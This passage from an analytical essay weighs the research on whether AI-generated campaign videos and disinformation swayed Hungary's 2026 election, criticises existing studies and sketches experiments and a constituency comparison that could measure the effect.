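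Research published since the Hungarian vote doesn't establish whether the AI campaign changed votes. In *Evaluating the Information Landscape of the 2026 Hungary Parliamentary Elections*, Hamilton (2026) asks whether Orbán's disinformation softened a defeat that was coming anyway or lost him an election he could have won. He concludes that it failed completely, because Fidesz relied on traditional media while internet users were turning against the government.

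Hamilton's survey data, however, end in 2023, before Tisza became a serious party and long before the AI campaign. In the 2023 data, people who used the internet more were less satisfied with the economy, education, democracy and the government. This could help explain why Magyar found an audience online, but it can't show what effect any video had in 2026. Hamilton acknowledges that the war and rising energy costs could also explain the fall in satisfaction. His claim that Orbán neglected social media is hard to accept, given that Fidesz and its allies paid for 87% of Hungary's political advertising on Google and Meta before the ban.

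*Public perceptions of Hungarian foreign policy in the spring of 2026* (2026) has better timing. It reports an online survey of 1,000 people, conducted between 19 March and 1 April, which found dissatisfaction with the government's foreign policy. But it reports only how many people gave each answer and leaves explaining them for later.

The same gap exists outside Hungary. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), published in November, notes that most earlier research on AI in elections looked at deceptive deepfakes and voters' trust rather than candidates' large-scale use of AI. It mentions a mayoral candidate in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake advertisement for losing. The candidate's explanation is weak evidence that the advertisement contributed to the loss, just as Fidesz's defeat is weak evidence that its videos failed.

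To separate the effect of AI from that of the message, researchers could show one group of voters an AI video, a second group the same scene with actors and a third group neither, then ask all three how they planned to vote. The difference between the first two groups would show the effect of using AI. The experiment would not capture the main advantage AI gave NEM and the anonymous accounts, which was the ability to make many videos quickly and cheaply. It would also measure the effect of only one viewing, while voters saw similar messages for months.

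Pest County constituency no. 5, where four anonymous pages ran 662 ads for AI videos, offers the closest thing to a natural experiment. If Bence Tuzson, the Fidesz candidate there, lost noticeably less support than Fidesz candidates in similar constituencies, that would be some evidence that the ads helped him. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. It would cover only one seat, held by a government minister, and would not separate the effect of AI from the effect of unusually heavy advertising.
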